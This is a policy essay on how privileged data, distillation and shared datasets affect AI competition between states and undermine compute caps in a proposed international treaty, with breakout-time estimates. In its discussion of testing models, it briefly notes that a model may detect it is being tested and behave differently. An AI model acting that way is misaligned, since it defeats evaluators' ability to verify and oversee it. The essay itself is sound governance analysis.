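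That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the outputs are cheap. At Grok 4's retail price of $15 per million output tokens, 400 billion tokens cost $6 million. A company that spends far more than that on training would buy the tokens for even a modest improvement.

The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is also inconclusive. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming benchmarks than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could cause that, since programming skill may be easier to copy. But Chinese developers with limited chips might also have chosen to work on programming first because customers pay for it.

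SemiAnalysis credits a large part of Kimi K2 Thinking's improvement to environments that its developer, Moonshot, bought from Surge, while Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude. Both could have helped, but they can't each account for most of the gain, and Moonshot's engineers and its own reinforcement learning must have contributed too. Distillation most likely shortens the time Chinese developers need to catch up on particular skills, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

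The chip time State B saves by not generating the text itself is too small to be the main benefit. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to generate 400 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the compute used in State B's training run. State B gains far more from the experiments, expert data and reinforcement learning that made State A's model good enough to copy.

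### Datasets that China gives away

China also wants other countries to train on its data. Forward Future, an AI newsletter, describes a Chinese push to become a major global supplier of training data, which includes the National Data Administration's June plan for datasets. According to the newsletter, Beijing aims to narrow the data gap with the United States and gain influence over AI.

The second aim is easier to understand. A university in Brazil that wants a model to read Chinese might use a free, well-organised corpus from Beijing. If censors have removed one side of a dispute from that corpus, the model may repeat the other side to users who don't know where its training data came from. Free datasets could also narrow the gap if foreign researchers correct them and publish improvements that Chinese developers can use.

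Publishing a dataset gives up any exclusive training advantage from it. But China can publish some data, such as encyclopaedic and scientific text, while restricting exports of other data, such as steelworks' operating logs. If it does, the size of its open collections would be a poor guide to the value of the data it keeps.

### What stays behind

Archives are less likely to leave a country than commissioned data because their owners have little reason to sell them. A ministry doesn't depend on repeat customers, and a hospital risks breaking privacy law by selling its records. A vendor like Mercor, by contrast, makes its best margins by reselling the same dataset.

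Rivals can still steal or buy a country's data. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) cited the theft of federal personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management and of Equifax's data on about half of all Americans. He added that China buys compiled data from vendors and gains sensor coverage through its position in markets such as commercial drones. These examples don't show that the data improved any model, and lists of names and credit accounts are unlikely to have helped much.

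| Data | Main routes abroad | What a rival gets | What it still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw archives | Theft | The files as they stood on one day | Later records, and staff who know what the codes mean |
| Commissioned data | Purchase, theft, or hiring the same experts | Tasks and grading rules ready for training | Tasks under exclusive contracts, and whatever the laboratories order next |
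| Model outputs | Distillation | Part of what the model learned, on the subjects of the questions | The original records, and a way to check the answers |
| Published datasets | Download | The whole dataset | Nothing |

State A can best protect an archive by keeping foreigners from using the models trained on it. It gives up almost nothing by restricting a model that detects faults in its own power grid, but restricting a general-purpose model would mean giving up foreign revenue. Data that improves narrow domestic models therefore has the best chance of staying exclusive.

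### Measuring the lag

A rival that copies every improvement may still stay behind if the leader keeps making new ones. Its disadvantage then depends on how fast data improves and how long copying takes:

lead in effective compute = (yearly gain from data)<sup>lag in years</sup>

Patel and Han put the gain from public text at a factor of 1.51 a year. Nobody knows whether the gain from commissioned data is the same, but if it were, a six-month lag would give State A a compute multiplier of 1.23, and a three-year lag would give it a multiplier of 3.4.

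The overall gap between American and Chinese models is a bad measure of this lag because it reflects differences in compute and spending as well as any difference in data. Chan told Congress in April that the best Chinese models trailed by several months or more, but he named compute as a constraint. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

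A better measure would follow one skill at a time. Suppose a vendor delivers spreadsheet tasks to one American laboratory in January under an exclusive contract, and the laboratory's April model is much better at spreadsheets. Researchers could count the months until a Chinese model does as well on tests that neither laboratory has seen, then compare that lag with the lag on skills for which nobody bought new data. Laboratories and vendors already have the delivery dates and test results.

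The vendor could include a harmless invented detail in its tasks, such as an odd invoice code that no real company uses, to help determine whether the rival copied the skill or learned it independently. If the rival's model reproduced the code, it would almost certainly have learned it, directly or indirectly, from those tasks. A model that caught up but didn't reproduce the code might have learned from other data, or it might have copied the skill without picking up the code.

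An American ban on sales to Chinese laboratories would provide another test. If purchased data matters as much as Dagher believes, Chinese progress on the office and programming tasks that vendors sell should slow relative to progress in mathematics, where a laboratory can generate its own problems. If it didn't slow within a year, either the purchases had added little or the Chinese laboratories had found other suppliers. Vendors' sales figures and the orders at firms such as UniPat would help to distinguish between these explanations.

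For archives, the best comparison would be between specialist models, such as two countries' systems for predicting hospital readmissions. The second country would have to start without access to the first one's files or model. If it caught up within months using its own patients' records, the first country would have gained very little time by keeping its archive secret.

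## What a data advantage does to an agreement that caps computing power

No treaty caps computing power for AI today. The fullest draft of one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft treaty's articles with a commentary on each.

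A compute cap works only if compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. If privileged data gives State A a compute multiplier of 2, State A will have better models than State B under the same cap, and will need only half as long to build a forbidden one.

### Breakout time with better data

The effect on breakout time follows from a short formula:

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (compute multiplier × operations per month)

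All the inputs here are illustrative. The forbidden capability takes 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with ordinary data, and each party has chips that perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations a month, or roughly 1,000 chips at the speed assumed for the two imaginary states. With ordinary data, breakout takes 24 months. A multiplier of 1.5 cuts this to 16 months, and a multiplier of 2 cuts it to 12.

Those figures assume that the data helps with the whole training run. State A's archive might help with medicine and engineering but do nothing for mathematics and programming. If a multiplier of 2 applies to only half of the training bill, that half takes 6 months instead of 12, the other half still takes 12, and the total is 18. When a share *s* of the bill benefits from a multiplier *M*, the breakout time in months is:

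24 × (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *M*)

| Multiplier | Helps the whole bill | Helps half of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 1.5 | 16 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 13.2 months |

The right-hand column never falls below 12 months, however good the data is. The measured gains from privileged records are on narrow tasks, so the share of training they make more efficient may well be smaller than half. An archive that made a tenth of the training ten times as efficient would save only about two months. Patel and Han's factor of 12 doesn't belong in this table, because better public text shortens both parties' breakout times without putting either ahead.

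The formula also assumes that the data is ready on the first day. If State A's engineers needed a year to link and clean the files, they could train on public text in the meantime, and a multiplier of 2 would then give 18 months instead of 12. They would want to prepare the files while the agreement still held.

Better data helps a party most when it cheats in secret with few chips. A party that openly seized 100,000 chips could perform 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a week, so a multiplier of 2 would save it less than four days. Reconnecting the chips and getting the staff in place would probably take longer. With 1,000 hidden chips, the same multiplier saves a year. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres equivalent to 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, but are unsure about ones equivalent to 1,000.

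### How the draft agreement treats data

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition with a technical body to check compliance. The limits, which Scher and colleagues call best guesses, are:

- no training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a three-hundredth of what each imaginary state uses
- no post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models that existed before the agreement
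- advance reporting and approval for any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations

The draft also restricts research, since better methods would otherwise make the limits meaningless. It counts "data curation, data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models. Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations may use only methods on an approved list, so State A could not apply a newly invented data filter to a large run.

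Nothing in these articles stops State A from gathering more data. A hospital that scans forty years of notes and links them to outcomes isn't doing research on training methods, and the draft even encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* rightly claims only that "to some extent, data quality improvements are also limited under our agreement". The draft mostly limits what engineers may newly learn about using data and does much less to limit the data itself.

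MIRI describes its upper limit as a gamble that 10<sup>24</sup> operations are too few for superintelligence, given the algorithms and data quality that existed before the agreement. Privileged data makes this gamble harder to judge. State A's archive also existed before the agreement, but if nobody has trained a large model on it, there is no direct evidence of how capable a model trained on it with 10<sup>24</sup> operations could be.

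Inspectors would see much of what goes into a large run. For any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a party must report "all training code, all training data" and an estimate of the compute. The technical body's staff get supervised access to the data, with logs of who looked at what and protection against copying. If they can't see enough, they may refuse the run. The commentary lists what these safeguards should protect, including personal health information, classified data, trade secrets and banking data.

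A ministry that holds such files would probably still object. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site. They may not take data away, but under Article X the technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". If State A were the U.S. or China, it would have to assume its main rival would learn what was in the archive, even if the files never left the building. State A could avoid this by keeping the archive out of every reported run.

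Small runs need no report. NYU Langone's hospital model, for example, took about a fifth of the operations that would require one. The technical body can also make exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Privileged records have some of their clearest uses in these fields. The exceptions make sense if the resulting models stay narrow, but they would also let State A practise turning its records into training data.

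The draft leaves more room for privileged data in the post-training of older models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the draft lets their owners keep them. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations allows training on about 170 billion tokens, more than a quarter of State A's imaginary archive. A few thousand graded cases would use a tiny fraction of that allowance. The definitions also don't make clear whether several runs on the same model count together toward the limit.

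The draft also leaves a gap for compute spent generating synthetic data. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and gives reinforcement learning and self-play among its examples, so a model's attempts during reinforcement learning probably count. Generating text for a later model to train on changes no parameters, and the definitions don't mention it. A party that kept only one generated token in four could use the full 10<sup>24</sup> operations for training and another 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for generation, and argue that it had stayed within the limit. Inspectors would still see the finished text, and the generation method would have to be on the approved list.

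European law is clearer on this point. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Crossing that threshold only brings extra duties for the developer, but a treaty could copy the counting rule.

The parties could respond to a data advantage by lowering the limits, although the draft makes this hard without the consent of the party that holds the advantage. The head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto.

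### Why chips are easier to inspect than data

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, favours checks on chips partly because chips are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find hidden chips, such as inspections, suppliers' records, and satellite or aerial images, including infrared. These methods work because a large data centre needs specialised equipment and gives off heat.

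State A's archive of 625 billion tokens would take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Satellites can't detect it, and storing it requires no unusual purchases. Video and sensor recordings need far more space, but a warehouse of storage drives looks the same whether it holds factory footage or films.

A promise to delete data is almost worthless because data can be copied. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Similarly, State A could destroy its archive of hospital files in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy. It would also be unlikely to want to destroy files that its doctors use every day.

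State A could also legally add to its data while the agreement was in force. The draft allows limits on yearly chip production, so that no party can stockpile chips for a quick breakout, but it has no similar rule for data. Suppose State A's multiplier rises from 1 to 2 over five years as its hospitals and railways link their records. In the example above, its breakout time would fall from 24 months to 12 without any violation. A rule against this would have to distinguish keeping good medical records from preparing to train a forbidden model, even though the two would look identical for most of those five years.

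The archives that a rival would most like to check are also the most secret. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which the openness needed to prove compliance can make a state less secure. A state might let foreigners inspect a weather archive, but it would be very unlikely to show them intelligence reports just to prove that the reports are useless for training. Barnett expects that states unwilling to admit inspectors to military data centres may also refuse access to classified AI research programmes.

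Better hardware would solve only part of this problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes mechanisms built into chips that could verify facts about a training run, including how much data it used, without revealing the exact figures. State B could use them to confirm that State A had trained on no more than 170 billion tokens, but it still would not know whether those tokens were web pages or hospital cases with confirmed outcomes, which matters far more than the number of tokens.

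### What recent research implies for data

Most research on verification concerns chips and algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names data as one of the three main drivers of AI progress, but only a few of the 28 ways it lists to check compliance with limits on research concern data directly. Inspectors could log and review training data for forbidden improvements. An agreement could restrict the amount of synthetic data, the models that may write it, or the subjects it covers. Developers could also guard valuable data, such as good reinforcement-learning environments, so that secret projects can't get it.

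Scher acknowledges that improvements in data could be hard to detect and define. Methods exist for proving that a model trained on particular data, but they need more work before inspectors could rely on them. One of his example rules would limit code to 5% of a model's training data, to keep models from becoming good at AI research. Such a rule suits a broad category like code, which software can recognise. A rule for "data that makes a model unusually capable" would be much harder to write, because engineers often learn which data does so only by training on it.

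Scher's findings about research are relevant here because learning how to use an archive takes experiments, and small ones are easy to hide, though his paper does not discuss state archives or the lawful accumulation of data during an agreement. He cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, for each of roughly half the innovations behind two leading models. Data experiments can be even smaller. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and by its figures such a cluster could do Patel and Han's largest training run in about ten minutes. Results from runs that small may not hold in large models, so State A would still need bigger, more visible runs before it could rely on its archive.

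Barnett examines how governments could lose any ability to restrain AI. He lists several developments that would weaken a compute threshold: training spread over many small sites, better algorithms, entirely new methods, and failed research restrictions. He does not list training data but probably should, since better data weakens a threshold the same way better algorithms do. He also warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. They would have the same reason to stockpile data, which costs less to store and is easier to explain.

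*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan (2026), models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. One country starts six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumes development on the first day of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.74 months because it has far more chips by then, even though neither country's known models have changed.

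The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties once catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. He chose the values behind these figures for illustration and did not estimate them from real countries.

Gan's model has no variable for training data, but the effect of a data advantage can be estimated roughly. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months. Suppose the trailing country has an archive with a multiplier of 2 and has kept it out of all its earlier training. Using the archive for the breakout would equal six more months of chip growth, so the agreement would stop being worthwhile at month 12.9 instead of 18.9. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because it treats a gain in training as a gain in all AI research.

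The result is more sensitive when the two countries have equal compute. In that version of the model, which leaves out learning from the leader, the trailing country catches up in 4.4 months. If monitoring cost half as much as in the main example, an agreement could begin as long as catching up took at least 3.45 months, so 4.4 months would be enough. By Gan's formula, a multiplier of 2 would cut the catch-up time to 3.3 months, and the agreement could no longer begin. Equal compute can therefore leave so little time to respond that even a modest difference in data matters.

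### Remedies and their costs

**Unequal caps** would correct a data advantage directly. If State A's multiplier is 2, allowing it 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a month, half of State B's allowance, gives both states a breakout time of 24 months. But if the true multiplier is 1.2, State A needs 40 months and State B still needs 24. State A would refuse to sign unless someone could show that its data was worth that much, and State B would have an incentive to exaggerate its value.

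Unequal limits have a discouraging history even when the parties can measure what they are limiting. Negotiators of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, agreed on how to measure a battleship's weight. The treaty allowed Japan three-fifths of the American tonnage in capital ships, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

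**Testing models** would avoid the need to estimate the data's value. The draft lets the technical body test models that parties train within the limits. Those parties must also use approved methods, so if State A's models kept beating State B's at the same compute, better data would be one of the few permitted explanations. Scher suggests looking for unexplained gains like this, but as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

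Such tests would miss an archive that State A was saving for a breakout. Their results could also mislead, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists further difficulties: making sure the developer has handed over the right model, keeping both sides' secrets safe, and designing tests that measure what matters. State A would have to let foreign officials examine its models, and State B would still get no guarantee about models State A had not yet trained.

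**Shared datasets** would give both states the same data, to the extent that State A was willing to share it. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal, but see the risk of misuse as the main limit on transfers from one state to another. Medical records could reveal patients' identities, and industrial logs could reveal trade secrets. State B also couldn't tell whether State A had shared its best files.

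Sharing the archive would remove State A's advantage, but it would also make the agreement more fragile. If the archive gives both states a multiplier of 2, their breakout times are equal, but each falls from 24 months to 12. Unless the states also reduced their chips, both might be safer if State A neither shared the archive nor trained on it.

A list of permitted corpora would do this more formally. Parties could use only agreed datasets in runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, just as the draft allows only approved methods. Inspectors could compare the data in a run with a reference copy, which is far easier than judging its quality. State A would also have no legal way to find out how much its archive would help in a large run.

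A fixed list of approved datasets would make models less useful, because it would soon be out of date on current events and every new medical or scientific dataset would need a rival's approval. If the parties made many exceptions, the list would restrict little. It also wouldn't restrain State A after a breakout, when State A would no longer care about permission.

**Lower thresholds** would leave a margin for data that nobody can measure. To allow for a multiplier of 3, the parties could reduce the upper limit from 10<sup>24</sup> operations to about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Both states would give up some useful AI, and MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would waste a great deal of value. Inspectors would also have to look for smaller runs. The 16 H100s that may remain unmonitored would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations but eight months to reach the reduced limit.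 To keep that time at two years, the parties would have to monitor any cluster of more than about five chips.

Lowering the limit on training runs would not slow a party that had decided to ignore it. To do that, the agreement would have to lower the limit on the chips each party holds. In the breakout example, halving both states' chips lengthens the breakout time to 24 months for State A, which has a multiplier of 2, and to 48 months for State B, which has none. This seems the most dependable remedy, because it works without access to anyone's archive and needs only a pessimistic guess at the multiplier. But it would also leave less computing power for the permitted AI services that people use every day, which run on the same chips.

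### When nobody knows what the rival's data is worth

Uncertainty about a data advantage might damage an agreement more than the advantage itself. Suppose State B needs 10 months to detect a breakout and respond. If it knew that State A's multiplier was 2, it would expect 12 months' warning and could accept the agreement or ask for a small adjustment to the caps. If it knows only that the multiplier is between 1 and 3, the warning could be anywhere from 8 to 24 months, and a cautious government would plan for 8, two months less than it needs.

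The true multiplier might be 1.1, which would leave almost 22 months, but State A can't easily prove this. It would have to open its archives, and even then it could be hiding others. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Hidden data is easier to imagine than hidden chips and harder to rule out. State B might respond by building up its own archives or keeping some chips in reserve, which would leave State A unsure of State B's intentions.

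This argument is convincing when the real advantage is small. It fails when the advantage is large, because knowing for certain that the multiplier was 3 would give State B no more time to respond. Uncertainty can also discourage cheating. State A may not know what its archive would add to a large model, and it can't find out without running experiments that inspectors might see. A government would be taking a serious risk if it broke a treaty in the hope that its tax and hospital files would double its effective compute.

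Gan's model does not cover this problem because it assumes that both sides know the payoffs and each other's capabilities. Gan notes that uncertainty about capabilities would need a more complicated model. In the existing model, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to the time available to respond. If State B plans for 8 months' warning when it has 24, it will demand three times as much monitoring as it needs, which alone could make the agreement not worth keeping.

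The two states could narrow the range by measuring the multiplier together. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked and that can process secret material without revealing it. State A could bring in part of its archive, train small models there with and without it, and release only the test scores. Runs of 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> operations would stay within the draft's limits and might show whether the gain shrinks as models grow. State B would have to accept that State A had chosen the files, and State A could make its archive look worthless by bringing tax returns and withholding accident investigations.
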